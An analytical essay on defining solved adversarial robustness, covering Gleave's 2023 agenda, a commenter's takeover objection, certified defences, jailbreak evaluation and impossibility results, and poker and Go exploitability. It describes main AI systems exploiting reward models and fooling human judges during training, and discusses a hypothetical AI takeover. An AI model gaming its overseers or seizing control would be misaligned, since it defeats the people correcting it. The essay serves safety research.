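# What it would mean to solve adversarial robustness: systems that cannot be exploited and systems that will not be

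## A definition of solved robustness and the objection to it

Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps behaving acceptably when an adversary chooses its inputs to make it fail. Researchers have studied it mostly in image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. Security researcher Nicholas Carlini gives the usual example in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A classifier labels a photograph of a cat "guacamole" with 99% confidence after someone changes its pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on the same weakness, gives a rough explanation. One pixel gets a little darker, another a little lighter, and the classifier is extremely sensitive to that particular combination of changes.

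The altered cat is an adversarial example. The attacker is whatever searches for a system's failures, which may be a person, a state, another AI or a training process. A training process doesn't want anything, but it repeatedly adjusts a system towards whatever scores well, so it tends to find any flaw in the scoring that rewards bad answers. Exploiting a system means making it fail in a way that serves the attacker, through inputs or circumstances the attacker chose.

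Carlini himself remarks that nobody would really bother with the cat example. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* gives two reasons to care about such failures anyway. Many real applications have to handle inputs from strangers. The failures also show how poorly people understand the systems they are building, which would be true even if no attacker ever turned up.

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which specifies who the attacker is, what access and resources they have, and what counts as success. An attacker may know only roughly how a classifier works, be able to send it pictures and read its answers, or have a complete copy. The attacker's skill also matters. Carlini's talk describes a defence, from a paper at a top computer security conference, whose classifier got about 92% of ordinary pictures right. After Carlini changed a single character in the attack, the classifier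 got only 5% of the attacked pictures right.

### The 2023 definition

In March 2023, FAR AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, published a research agenda, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, under the name of its chief executive, Adam Gleave. His best guess was that a moderately resourced attacker could exploit every machine learning system of the time that did anything non-trivial. Making systems more capable had not solved the problem, and he thought it would probably persist in transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

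For his estimate, Gleave counts adversarial robustness as solved if "systems cannot be practically exploited to cause catastrophic outcomes". He calls this a low bar. It would still be met if attackers could permanently trick AI systems into handing over 10% more resources in a trade. Attackers could also divert most of an AI's resources for a time, provided that they caused no permanent harm and eventually ran out of such tricks.

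Later in the post, a toy example describes a self-driving car that gets a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and loses 10 for a crash. Because of a flaw, it also gets 3 for circling the block whenever it sees stickers on the road signs. An attacker can therefore place stickers to keep the car circling, since that earns it more than reaching its destination. The attacker has exploited the car, but the outcome is tolerable by Gleave's standard because the passengers are late and nobody has died.

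The 10% in Gleave's trading example applies to a single trade, and he sets no limit on the number of trades. An AI that lost a tenth of everything it held in each of seven trades would have less than half left. Presumably he would call that a failure once the total loss became catastrophic, so the standard depends mostly on what counts as "catastrophic" and very little on the percentage.

### Three outcomes

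Gleave gives subjective probabilities of 20% that adversarial robustness will be solved before transformative AI, 45% that it will be solved afterwards, and 35% that it will never be solved. The last two add up to an 80% chance that the first transformative systems will be exploitable, and he bases the rest of his agenda on this figure.

The 20% reflects a decade of slow progress. DensePure, the leading defence of its kind in 2022, guaranteed mathematically that no change below a certain size could spoil the label for 77.8% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. For changes up to three times as large, which people would still not see, the guarantee covered only 54.6%. Gleave accepts that a sudden insight is possible. He also finds it plausible that today's systems fail because they are less intelligent than they seem, and that truly intelligent systems might not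 have this weakness. But he adds that this argument should mostly comfort people who think transformative AI is decades off.

He expects much more money to go into the problem after transformative AI arrives, because a large part of the world economy will then run on vulnerable systems. AI may also do some of the research, though attackers will get the same help. He cites cryptography as a precedent for defenders eventually winning. Codebreakers beat one cipher after another for a very long time. The Data Encryption Standard of 1975 was broken in 1999, largely because its keys were too short. Its successor, which the United States adopted in 2001, has held up under wide scrutiny, and experts still believe it is secure in practice.

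The 35% is based on the idea that better machine learning improves both attack and defence, so the balance between them may never shift. Gleave also points out that human-level intelligence has not made humans robust. Some cult members have given up their possessions, liberty and even their lives to a manipulator.

### Main systems and helper systems

Gleave worries most about an exploit that the public might never see. The main system is the AI that acts in the world, for instance by talking to users, and helper systems train or check it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, the helper is a reward model. People could never rate enough answers themselves, so they rate a sample, the reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the main system trains on those predictions.

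The reward model may have a blind spot. Gleave notes that reward models for text have given high marks to gibberish. Training pushes the main system towards whatever earns high marks, so the people running the training have to add a penalty for straying too far from the original model. Gibberish is easy to spot, but in another case he mentions, the system learned to fool human judges by appearing to have grasped an object when it had not.

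Gleave thinks an exploitable main system with good aims is not necessarily dangerous. Outsiders might misuse it, but a capable enough system could find and repair its own flaws. A helper that fails during training is worse, because the main system may come out misaligned (pursuing aims its makers never intended), and the helper was the tool that should have caught this. He expects catastrophe to come from a highly capable misaligned AI that a fooled helper let through, or that a well-meaning but exploitable AI could not hold in check, rather than directly from someone attacking an AI.

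Gleave also rates five approaches to training or checking AI on two separate scales: the main system's ability to exploit the helper and its incentive to do so. He rates training on a reward model as medium for ability, high for incentive and high for overall risk. In another proposal, imitative iterated distillation and amplification, a model that imitates people tackles harder questions by consulting copies of itself. He rates ability there as high, since the model is well placed to find its own weak points, but incentive as low and overall risk as medium. His scheme therefore treats a helper that the main system could exploit but has little incentive to exploit as safer than one it has a strong incentive to exploit.

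### The objection

A commenter, VojtaKovarik, objected to the definition. According to their profile, VojtaKovarik is an alignment researcher with a background in mathematics and game theory. They call the objection a quibble and make it in a few sentences, but it has significant implications.

A system may have a serious flaw that an attacker who found it could use to cause a catastrophe. If nobody tries, whether because the attackers are busy elsewhere, are afraid, have never thought of it, or for any other reason, no catastrophe by exploitation occurs. On VojtaKovarik's reading, making sure that nobody tries is then one way of "solving" adversarial robustness, and it requires no change to the system.

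The comment gives an example: "exploitable AI that takes over the world is no longer exploitable". If an AI gained so much power that no person, state or other AI could overrule it, nobody could exploit its flaws, however many it had. The problem would then be solved according to the definition, even though the AI takeover that people feared had happened.

From this VojtaKovarik concludes that a lot rests on how one separates "cannot be exploited" from "will not be exploited".

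The first step may be just a play on words. Most people would agree that a safe nobody tries to open can still be opened. Getting from "nobody tries" to "cannot" requires reading "practically" as "given the people who are actually around and what they want". That reading is a stretch, but not a crazy one, since people do call something practically impossible when they mean that it isn't going to happen.

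The takeover example is the stronger of the two because it does not stretch the meaning of "cannot". After a takeover, would-be attackers may badly want to exploit the AI but lack the means. They cannot exploit it in the ordinary sense of the word, even though its flaws all remain, so distinguishing ability from will does not rule out this example. The attackers' situation has changed, and the definition does not account for that because it has no threat model. It specifies neither an attacker nor the level of access or resources an attacker must have before a failed attack counts in the system's favour.

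The loophole is also narrower for helpers than for main systems. A main system out in the world can go unexploited simply because, by luck, nobody attacks it. A reward model is under constant attack while a main system trains on it, because the training itself pushes the main system to exploit the reward model's weak points. Ensuring that a vulnerable reward model will not be exploited therefore requires changing the training so that it stops pushing against those weak points, which is itself an engineering project.

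VojtaKovarik adds that for some people, whom the comment does not identify, this distinction is "close to being a crux" about the importance of all this research, meaning that changing their minds about it would change their conclusion. Elsewhere, discussing attacks on Go programs, VojtaKovarik sketched a view on which such results are a curiosity at best, because once the one hole is fixed, perhaps no other will ever be found, since hardly anyone has a reason to look. Someone with that view can accept every experimental result in the field and still see no urgency in it, while someone who thinks that motives change quickly once the stakes rise will want the holes closed before that happens. This fits the remark about a crux well, but the remark is one researcher's impression of how other people think and is not based on a survey.

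VojtaKovarik also doubted that transformative AI is the right dividing line for the three outcomes in Gleave's forecast. In a longer comment, VojtaKovarik argued that what matters for an alignment failure or an AI takeover is when the first AI that could gain control of everything arrives, and that this could happen tomorrow, when AI has automated a quarter of economically relevant work, half a year after it has automated all of it, or never.

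Gleave replied to several other readers under the post, including one at length about reward models. Nobody in the thread replied to the quibble, so his answer has to be inferred from what he had already written.

### The case for the original wording

There is quite a good answer to the objection, and it starts with the word "practically". When Gleave compares AI with ordinary software, he grants that most major operating systems almost certainly have flaws that would let an attacker take over a machine remotely. He still considers software much more secure than AI, because most attackers couldn't find such a flaw. He treats a successful cipher the same way, as secure in practice, without claiming that an attack is impossible in principle. In both comparisons, "practically" refers to what an attack would demand of a determined attacker, not to whether anyone is determined to attack.

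He also separates untested systems from robust ones. He writes that defences for AI fall into those that attackers have broken and those that nobody has yet made a concerted effort to break. He would not need the second group if he thought that being left alone was as good as being robust.

The clearest evidence that Gleave meant technical protection by "solved" is his account of the 35%, the worlds in which nobody ever solves the problem. He describes several fallbacks that might still keep those worlds stable. States might refrain from attacking each other's AI systems for fear of retaliation. The AI systems might agree not to exploit one another, perhaps even altering themselves so that they could not. Or a single AI might gain such a lead that it could defend itself against everyone else, which is very nearly the reader's own example. Exploitation is rare or absent in each of these worlds,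 yet Gleave counts them all as "never solved".

So the objection applies to the definition's wording but not to its intended meaning. It still matters, because people who quote a definition rarely include the text around it. Read literally, the definition also moves a takeover by a flawed AI from the 35% for "never" to the 45% for "after transformative AI". Gleave describes that second outcome as good news because sufficiently advanced systems will not be exploitable.

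The defence of "catastrophic" is simpler. If "solved" meant no errors at all, hardly anything beyond noughts and crosses would ever qualify, the figure for "never" would be close to 100%, and the forecast would be uninformative. Ruling out only catastrophic errors makes all three outcomes real possibilities. It also fits the agenda's purpose of avoiding disasters, since it allows minor failures such as stickers that send a car round the block.

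Defining solved robustness by what attackers can bring about also makes it easier to check. The version of the post that Gleave shared for discussion invited readers to record their own probabilities before reading his, and such forecasts need an outcome that somebody can later observe. People would probably notice if attackers caused a catastrophe by exploiting AI. But nobody will ever observe that no harmful input exists for a system that accepts any text or picture, because there are far too many inputs to try.

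These defences conflict. The definition withstands the objection because Gleave meant technical protection, whoever is attacking, but the forecast is checkable because it concerns visible events. Suppose ten years pass after transformative AI with no catastrophe of this kind. A judge who knew only this could not tell whether the systems were sound or the attackers lacked resources, were afraid to act, or had gone. The judge would also have to know who tried, how hard, and with what resources. Cryptographers can give a similar account of their best cipher, because skilled people have spent decades attacking it in public. The 2023 definition does not require such a record, and without one "cannot be exploited" might mean that no attack exists, that none is affordable, that none is worthwhile, or that none happens.

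## Four meanings of "cannot be exploited"

"No attack exists" is the strongest of these claims. To make it, someone has to specify which attacks are permitted, for instance every change to a picture below a certain size, and how much harm each would do. The claim is then a bound on the worst case:

max harm(a) ≤ ε, over all permitted attacks a

Here ε is the maximum tolerable harm. Under Gleave's definition, ε would be just below catastrophic harm. The formula doesn't account for how likely an attack is, so one input among trillions that causes more harm than ε refutes the claim, even if nobody would ever think of it. Testers can try every permitted attack only on a very small system, so establishing the claim usually requires a mathematical proof.

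"No attack is affordable" means that attacks may exist, but an attacker with stated resources has at most a negligible chance of finding and running one. The resources have to be specific (hours of skilled work, computing time, money), because a system that withstands a student with a laptop may not withstand a state. The evidence could be a mathematical argument that every successful attack needs more than those resources. Without such an argument, the evidence has to be a record of capable people who knew the defence, used those resources and failed.

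Researchers have tried to measure this for ordinary computers. A *Conference Report* on COMPASS '96, a meeting about computer assurance, describes a Swedish experiment in which students tried to break into a system. The time they needed followed an exponential distribution with a mean of four hours. Under that distribution, an attacker has about a 4% chance of getting in within ten minutes, 22% within an hour and 99.8% within a day. The researchers used students because they had no data on real intruders.

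"No attack is worthwhile" means that attackers could succeed but would expect to lose more than they gain. Suppose an attack costs $100,000 and has a 50% chance of bringing in $1 million. The attacker also has a 50% chance of a punishment as bad as losing $1 million. The expected gain is $500,000 and the expected cost is $600,000, so a sensible attacker wouldn't try. If the payoff doubles, the attack becomes worthwhile even though the system hasn't changed. The evidence therefore has to be mostly about what attackers want, what they can lose, and whether anyone could trace an attack to them. It also has to cover every attacker with access, including those who don't mind being punished.

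"No attack happens" is the weakest claim, and the only one that "will not be exploited" makes. It can be written as an expected quantity for a given period:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

If any of the three factors is zero, so is the expected harm. Incident records are the natural evidence, but they cover only past exploits that somebody noticed.

Each claim implies the weaker ones, with one reservation. If no attack exists, then no attacker has the resources to carry one out, and an attack that nobody has the resources to carry out isn't worth attempting. But attackers can be expected to avoid worthless attacks only if they understand their own interests and act on them. The weaker claims don't imply the stronger ones, as the takeover example shows.

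### Two systems with the same record

Suppose two systems do equal harm whenever an attack succeeds. Attackers constantly attack System A and almost always fail. They rarely attack System B, which has no defence.

| | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Expected successes a year | Expected successes after 10,000 more attempts a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
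| System B | 1 in ten years | certain | 0.1 | about 10,000 |

Incident records would not distinguish A from B. If B's rare attempts come at random, each system has about a 37% chance of going ten years without an exploit. A log of failed attempts would distinguish them, since it would show about 100,000 on A in that time and none on B.

The difference matters when the number of attempts changes. Each extra attempt raises the expected number of successes by a hundred-thousandth for A and by one for B. "Will not be exploited" describes both systems equally well until someone tries to exploit B.

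A's figure, though, is based on treating each attempt as independent of the others. An attacker who finds a hole can use it again or tell others about it, and an AI model may run as thousands of identical copies that all have the hole. If every attacker learned of a hole and the owner took a month to close it, A could suffer about 800 successful attacks from that one discovery. The 1 in 100,000 is therefore better read as the chance that a fresh attempt finds a new hole. How much harm follows depends a lot on how fast the owner notices and repairs it.

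### What a proof covers for image classifiers

Image classifiers best show what it takes in practice to guarantee that no attack exists. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to obtain such a guarantee for a large classifier. The method makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to the pixels of each, has an ordinary classifier label all the copies, and returns the most common label. The noise is much larger than the attacker's change, so it masks the change.

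Suppose the classifier labels a noisy copy "cat" with probability p. The smoothed classifier then keeps the label "cat" for every altered picture within the distance

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. To give a sense of scale, Cohen and colleagues note that a distance of 1 would allow an attacker to change one pixel by 255 brightness steps, which is the full range, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each.

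The proof bounds how much a shift can reduce the share of "cat" labels. An attacker who moves the picture by a distance d also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. The new cloud still overlaps with the old one, so the share can fall only as far as Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, a shift of 0.5 leaves at least 91% of the copies labeled "cat", and a shift of 1 leaves at least 63%. At 1.16 the guaranteed share falls to one half, and another label could win.

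The proof covers only changes within that distance. A second theorem shows that for any larger change, some classifier with the same p would get the picture wrong. The actual classifier may still get it right, but knowing p isn't enough to rule out an error. A large sticker on the object can easily exceed the distance, and the proof doesn't cover attacks that do.

The guarantee has two limits even within distance R. Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and accepted a chance of up to 0.1% that a certificate was wrong. The smoothed classifier also abstains when the vote among the copies is too close, and an attacker can make it abstain most of the time with a change slightly smaller than R. This doesn't violate the guarantee about labels, but it would suit an attacker who only wanted the system to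 stop working.

On ImageNet, the 2019 method could certify a correct label for 49% of pictures at a distance of 0.5, using a classifier that labelled 67% of unaltered pictures correctly. At a distance of 3, it could certify 12%, and accuracy on unaltered pictures fell to 44% because guaranteeing labels over a larger distance requires more noise. DensePure had beaten these figures by 2022.

We can judge a defence without a proof only by testing it against attacks. The most successful defence of this kind, adversarial training, finds altered pictures that fool the classifier and adds them to its training set. The trained classifier may withstand every known attack, but Cohen and colleagues point out that this shows only that those particular attacks failed. Stronger attackers later broke many defences without proofs.

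Neither approach has solved the problem. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that even robustness to small, bounded changes in an image remained "largely unsolved" after a decade of work, and that many tests of defences still lacked rigour. This is a judgement by researchers experienced in attacking models rather than a measurement, but it concerns the easiest version of the problem, in which everyone agrees on which changes are permitted and what counts as a mistake.

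### Why success is harder to define for language models

Researchers who study language models have neither of those agreements. A small change to a picture of a cat should not change its label, so it makes sense to limit the size of the change. A jailbreak is a text that gets a model to produce content its safeguards should block. That content should never appear whatever the user types, so there is no natural limit on the input, and researchers usually permit any text. Some of the threat models that Rando and colleagues describe go further and let attackers retrain the model or remove parts of it. This would make attacking an image classifier trivial, because the attacker could train it to be useless. An attacker who wants dangerous information from a language model still needs the model to produce that information, but doesn't care what else stops working.

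The harm side of the formula is just as unclear. Nobody has a formal definition of harmful text, so testers often ask another language model to judge the answers. Many of these judges count anything other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. An attack may also fool the judge along with the model, or a defence may use the same judge internally and block whatever it flags, which guarantees a perfect score. Human judges aren't necessarily better, since someone without expertise can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

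Rando and colleagues also mention a user who supplies a harmful text and asks a model to repeat it. The output is harmful, but the attacker already had it. A worst-case bound on harmful *text* would count this as a failure, while a bound on what the attacker *gains* would not. Conversely, a model that refuses every request passes any test of harm but is useless, so a sensible definition has to include some measure of usefulness.

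These problems also weaken the evidence for "no attack is affordable." For images, automated searches reliably found stronger attacks than people did, but in early 2025 human experts still found the best attacks on language models, so a failed automated search was only weak evidence that a language model was robust. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a record of failed attacks may describe a version that no longer exists.

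Rando and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers disagree. Some think jailbreaks might be conceptually simpler than altered pictures, because a model only has to avoid one kind of behaviour everywhere, whereas a classifier has to apply every label correctly. Others think that layers of imperfect defences could make a successful attack improbable enough. This second view replaces "no attack exists" with a low chance of success, which is a reasonable standard if someone also counts the attempts.

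Gleave's standard avoids part of the difficulty, because people would agree on whether something is a catastrophe much more readily than on whether a paragraph is rude or risky. But a tester would still have to work out which of the text and actions a model produces could lead to a catastrophe.

Rando and colleagues recommend that scientific work concentrate on narrow, exactly defined problems. Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), gives an example for models that make discrete decisions, such as which of two answers is better. The thesis proves, under its assumptions, that if a model keeps its decision under small changes to the text with an average probability R, the model's vulnerability is at most 1 − R, or 5% when R is 0.95. The proof covers only attacks confined to such small changes, and Maloyan offers an empirical model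 for other attacks.

### What the impossibility results rule out

Several papers claim to prove that defences for language models must be incomplete. Such a proof counts against "no attack exists" with little further argument. It counts against "no attack is affordable" only if it also shows that someone could find the attacks with modest resources.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, come closest to showing this. They treat a model as a mixture of an ill-behaved part with weight α and a well-behaved part with weight 1 − α. Safety training can make α tiny. But each sentence of a prompt is evidence about which part the text belongs to, and the model adjusts the weights accordingly, rather as a reader revises a guess about who wrote an anonymous letter. If each sentence can separate the two parts by at least β, measured on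 a logarithmic scale, then there is a prompt of

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences that brings the whole model within ε of the ill-behaved part's level of bad behaviour.

Because of the logarithm, even large improvements in defence force an attacker to write only a slightly longer prompt. With β = 20, a value that Wolf and colleagues estimated for one behaviour, making α a million times smaller lengthens the prompt by only about 0.7 of a sentence. Generating 1,000 answers and choosing the best-behaved one adds about a third of a sentence. They tested the theory on a 2023 chat model, Llama 2 13B. They predicted that about three sentences would be enough, and the model began to misbehave at roughly that length. A standing instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

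So the result concerns how much computation it takes to find the prompts, as well as whether they exist, and Wolf and colleagues describe them as computationally tractable. But it depends on some strong assumptions. The model must contain an ill-behaved part that stays ill-behaved after every prompt, and the theorem would not apply if training removed this part completely. The experimenters couldn't extract such a part from a real model, so they used a copy trained to misbehave as a stand-in. The behaviour they report in most detail was a lack of agreeableness, which is much less serious than catastrophic behaviour. The theorem also covers only the model itself, without a separate filter that might block the prompt.

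*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for some models, an attacker can use little computing to produce harmful prompts that no much faster filter can distinguish from innocent ones. The main proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are messages that anyone can lock quickly but nobody can open without a fixed, larger amount of computing, so the model has enough time to open them but the filter does not. A further result shows that a filter that checks the model's answers can fail even if it has more computing power than the model, though the definition of harmful is also constructed for the proof.

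This result depends on limited computing power, since the attacker needs little compute and the defender needs much more. But it proves only that some models have this weakness, and Ball and colleagues admit that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. They reply that contrived flaws often become real ones, and cite a weakness in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that seemed artificial until thieves used it to steal over $60 million in 2016. That is a good reason to doubt a general promise that filters using little compute will be enough, but it doesn't show that the filter on any particular model fails. Ball and colleagues also argue that a filter as powerful as the model would be pointless, because one could use the filter instead of the model. But a second check that needs that much compute is worth running when the alternative is a catastrophe.

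*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that no wrapper that rewrites prompts before the model reads them can do three things at once: give similar prompts similar rewrites, leave every safe prompt unchanged, and make every output strictly safe. For example, say prompts are points on a line from 0 to 1, the harm score equals the position, and anything below 0.5 is safe. The wrapper has to leave every point below 0.5 unchanged, including 0.49 and 0.4999. Since it can't make sudden jumps, it also has to leave 0.5 unchanged, so the output there has a harm score of 0.5, which is not below the safety threshold.

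That is a very small failure. A wrapper that moved 0.6 to 0.4 and 0.7 to 0.3, and treated the other unsafe points in the same way, would satisfy every condition of the theorem, and no prompt would end up above the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues have a stronger version in which a whole region of prompts stays unsafe. It requires the harm score to climb much more steeply towards the unsafe side than along the directions in which the wrapper moves prompts, and they report finding this in two models. Neither version applies to training the model differently, checking its outputs or rejecting a prompt. Neither estimates how long an attacker would need to find the bad prompts, so the theorem doesn't address "no attack is affordable".

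The broadest claim has the weakest support. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that any set of guardrails will miss some harmful prompts. But the unprovable statement in the proof is about the length of the shortest program that could output a given prompt. A guardrail doesn't need to know that length to block the prompt, and a guardrail that blocked every prompt would stop all the harmful ones. Vassilev notes that the proof gives attackers no method for constructing such prompts, and recommends that defenders keep searching for new attacks and updating their rules.

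### What observation can settle

For most systems, then, people will have neither a proof of security nor a convincing proof that security is impossible. They will have to rely on evidence from attacks that succeed or fail. Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that one successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure.

A single break refutes the claim that a set of precautions is sufficient, but no observation can refute the claim that a precaution is *necessary*. That would take a system shown to be secure without it, and by Herley's argument nobody can show that any system is secure. Schneier, in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, quotes Herley's conclusion that new information can only ratchet precautions upwards, because people find reasons to add precautions but never evidence that would let them remove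 one.

Herley's slides for a talk on the subject, *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), illustrate the consequences with password advice. The standard advice is to use a random password for every account and never reuse one. With 100 accounts and 40 random bits per password, a user would have to memorise 4,000 bits, plus another 524 to remember which password belongs to which account. That is equivalent to memorising 1,361 digits of pi. Hardly anyone can do this, but no observation could refute the claim that it is necessary.

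The claim that every advanced AI can be exploited has the same problem. No system could be shown to be a counterexample, because a cleverer attacker might still break it. Gleave's guess about the systems of 2023 is easier to test because it specifies a *moderately resourced* attacker. Anyone could hire a few such attackers and see whether they failed.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) takes a relaxed view of the asymmetry and compares security with the rest of science. The philosopher Karl Popper held that theories progress through attempts to refute them, and Imre Lakatos found the same pattern in mathematics, where a counterexample leads to a better theorem. On this view, security claims should improve the same way. That seems right for a web browser, whose makers can repair it after someone breaks it, but it is less comforting if the first counterexample might be a catastrophe.

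Cryptographers have a better definition, which includes the attacker's resources. An attacker can always try every key, so they don't usually claim that no attack exists. A typical definition counts a cipher as secure if no attacker limited to t steps of computation has more than a tiny probability ε of succeeding. The Data Encryption Standard had 56-bit keys, and a machine that tried a trillion keys a second would get through all of them in about 20 hours. With the 128-bit keys of its successor, the same search would take about ten billion billion years, so the attack still exists but is impractical.

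A single attack within the budget still refutes a claim of security, but cryptographers can now also refute a claim that a feature is necessary, by proving that a design without it meets the definition. The proof usually assumes that some mathematical problem is hard. Herley's asymmetry still applies to that assumption, because the failure of many clever people to solve the problem doesn't prove that it is hard.

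A definition of this kind is only as good as its description of the attacker. The *Status Report on the First Round* of the competition to replace the Data Encryption Standard discusses a candidate called DFC, whose designers offered "provable" security against certain attacks. Other researchers then attacked weakened versions of it with methods outside the designers' mathematical model. *The HACMS program*, an account of an effort to eliminate exploitable bugs by proof, gives a similar example from ordinary software. A stress test of compilers, the programs that translate code for a machine to run, found 325 bugs, including a few in CompCert, whose makers had proved it correct. Those bugs were in an unproved component and in CompCert's model of the hardware. In six years of computing time, the testers found no wrong translations in the part that the proof covered, although they had found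 such errors in every other compiler they tried.

Many designers never specify an attacker. *Biological Complexity and Cryptographic Secrecy* audited 24 security claims about schemes that derive secret keys from biological data and found none fully supported, often for this reason. Several designers had offered statistical tests showing that their keys looked random, but an attacker may still be able to reproduce keys that look random.

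An AI developer could adopt the cryptographers' definition now by stating an attacker's budget and a maximum chance of success. Matching the long public record behind the best ciphers would be much harder, because each round of training produces a new model, and past failures to break the old one may no longer count as evidence of security. Cryptographers can also lengthen the key when computers get faster, but nobody has found a setting that makes attacking an AI model take a billion times more work while leaving the model useful.

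## Game programs: near-unexploitable poker and exploitable Go

The rules of a game settle in advance what researchers dispute for language models, namely what an attacker may do and how bad each outcome is. This makes it possible to say exactly how exploitable a player is, at least in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player always wins what the other loses. Each side in such a game has a strategy that guarantees a certain average result against any opponent. That result is the value of the game. The exploitability of a strategy s is what a perfectly chosen opponent can win beyond it:

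exploitability(s) = max over all opponents (opponent's average winnings against s) − value of the game to the opponent

In rock-paper-scissors at $1 a game, a player who picks each option a third of the time breaks even against everyone, so the game's value is zero. If a player instead picks rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always picks paper wins half the games, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 25 cents a game. Always picking rock would break even, and always picking scissors would lose 25 cents a game. No mixture of the three does better than always picking paper, so the strategy's exploitability is 25 cents a game.

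Most opponents would not expose the habit of favoring rock. An opponent who picks at random breaks even against it, and one who plays scissors too often loses money. The rock player would be the champion of a club full of scissors players while remaining just as exploitable.

### A poker strategy that loses almost nothing

Poker is much harder to analyse because the players can't see each other's cards. Heads-up limit Texas hold'em, which has two players and fixed bet sizes, is the smallest version that people play competitively. It still has about 319 trillion decision points, or 13.8 trillion if equivalent situations count only once.

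In 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues presented a very nearly unexploitable strategy for a two-player poker game in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*. Their program, Cepheus, found the strategy by playing against itself and tracking its regret, which is how much more it would have won by acting differently. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks rock and loses to paper would have gained 1 by picking paper (a draw) and 2 by picking scissors (a win). The player next picks paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3, and keeps adding to the totals after every game. When two such players face each other, each keeps correcting for the other's habits, and their average regret shrinks towards zero, so neither could have done much better with any single fixed strategy. Their average strategies therefore approach a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing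 strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

For poker, the program keeps a separate total for every action at every decision point. Bowling and colleagues used a new variant of the method, CFR+, which resets any negative total to zero. Suppose folding has a total of −100 in some situation and then turns out to be worth 5. The older method would raise the total to −95 and still not fold there. CFR+ would have reset the total to zero, so it would rise to 5 and the program would start folding immediately. CFR+ also works through the whole game on every pass, whereas most earlier versions sampled parts of it. The 1,579 passes took 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 computers, or about 900 years of work for a single processor core.

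Bowling and colleagues then computed the best possible opponent for the finished strategy. That opponent would win an average of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the unit of stakes. The claim to have solved the game depends more on this calculation than on the theory of regret, because the theory covers a player's average strategy over the whole run. Bowling and colleagues instead kept the latest strategy, which turned out to be less exploitable than the average.

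The strategy isn't perfect, so they called the game "essentially" solved and specified what that meant. Imagine someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, always using the best possible counter-strategy. That is about 61 million hands. The luck in a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the threshold is

1.64 × 5 / √(200 × 12 × 365 × 70) ≈ 0.00105 big blinds per hand

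Below roughly this figure, a lifetime of play would not be enough to establish with 95% confidence that the strategy loses anything. With a big blind of $10, the perfect opponent could expect to win about $605,000 from Cepheus over the 70 years, but the standard deviation from luck would be about $390,000, so the opponent would have roughly a 6% chance of finishing behind. Bowling said in the University of Alberta's *Poker playing program knows when to fold 'em* (2015) that such players "still cannot be certain they are actually winning."

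Unlike Gleave's definition, this definition of "solved" specifies an attacker, who knows the strategy completely and never makes a mistake but has only one human lifetime to play. That limit would hardly restrict another program, which could play the same 61 million hands in under 26 days by playing a thousand tables at once. After a year it would have played about 876 million, enough to tell that it was winning, but its average winnings would still be less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand. The human lifetime is only a reason to treat such a small loss as zero, while the bound on the loss holds against every opponent who follows the rules.

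### Why match results didn't reveal the weakness

In an extended version of the paper, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) also used Cepheus as a near-perfect opponent to test older programs. They compared what each program lost to Cepheus with what it would lose to its own worst-case opponent, measuring both in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Program | Loss to Cepheus | Loss to worst-case opponent |
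|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 22.2 | 235.3 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 22.5 | 266.8 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 | 440.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 | 106.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 9.2 | 37.1 |

Polaris narrowly beat human professionals in a 2008 match, but it was still highly exploitable. A professional typically hopes to win 50 thousandths of a big blind per hand from a weaker player, and a worst-case opponent would have won almost five times that from Polaris. Hyperborean 2009 was far more exploitable than its predecessor, although it apparently did a little better against Cepheus. Its designers had used a technique that allowed a more detailed strategy but gave no guarantee about the worst case.

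Cepheus, an almost perfect player, failed to expose these weaknesses because it doesn't search for them. It plays the same strategy against everyone and wins only what opponents lose through their own mistakes against that strategy. Finding out how much a program can lose requires an opponent built to beat it.

### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The game has about 10¹⁷² possible states, far too many for anyone to compute a best response. Attacking a program can only show that its exploitability is at least a certain amount, so a failed attack doesn't put an upper limit on it.

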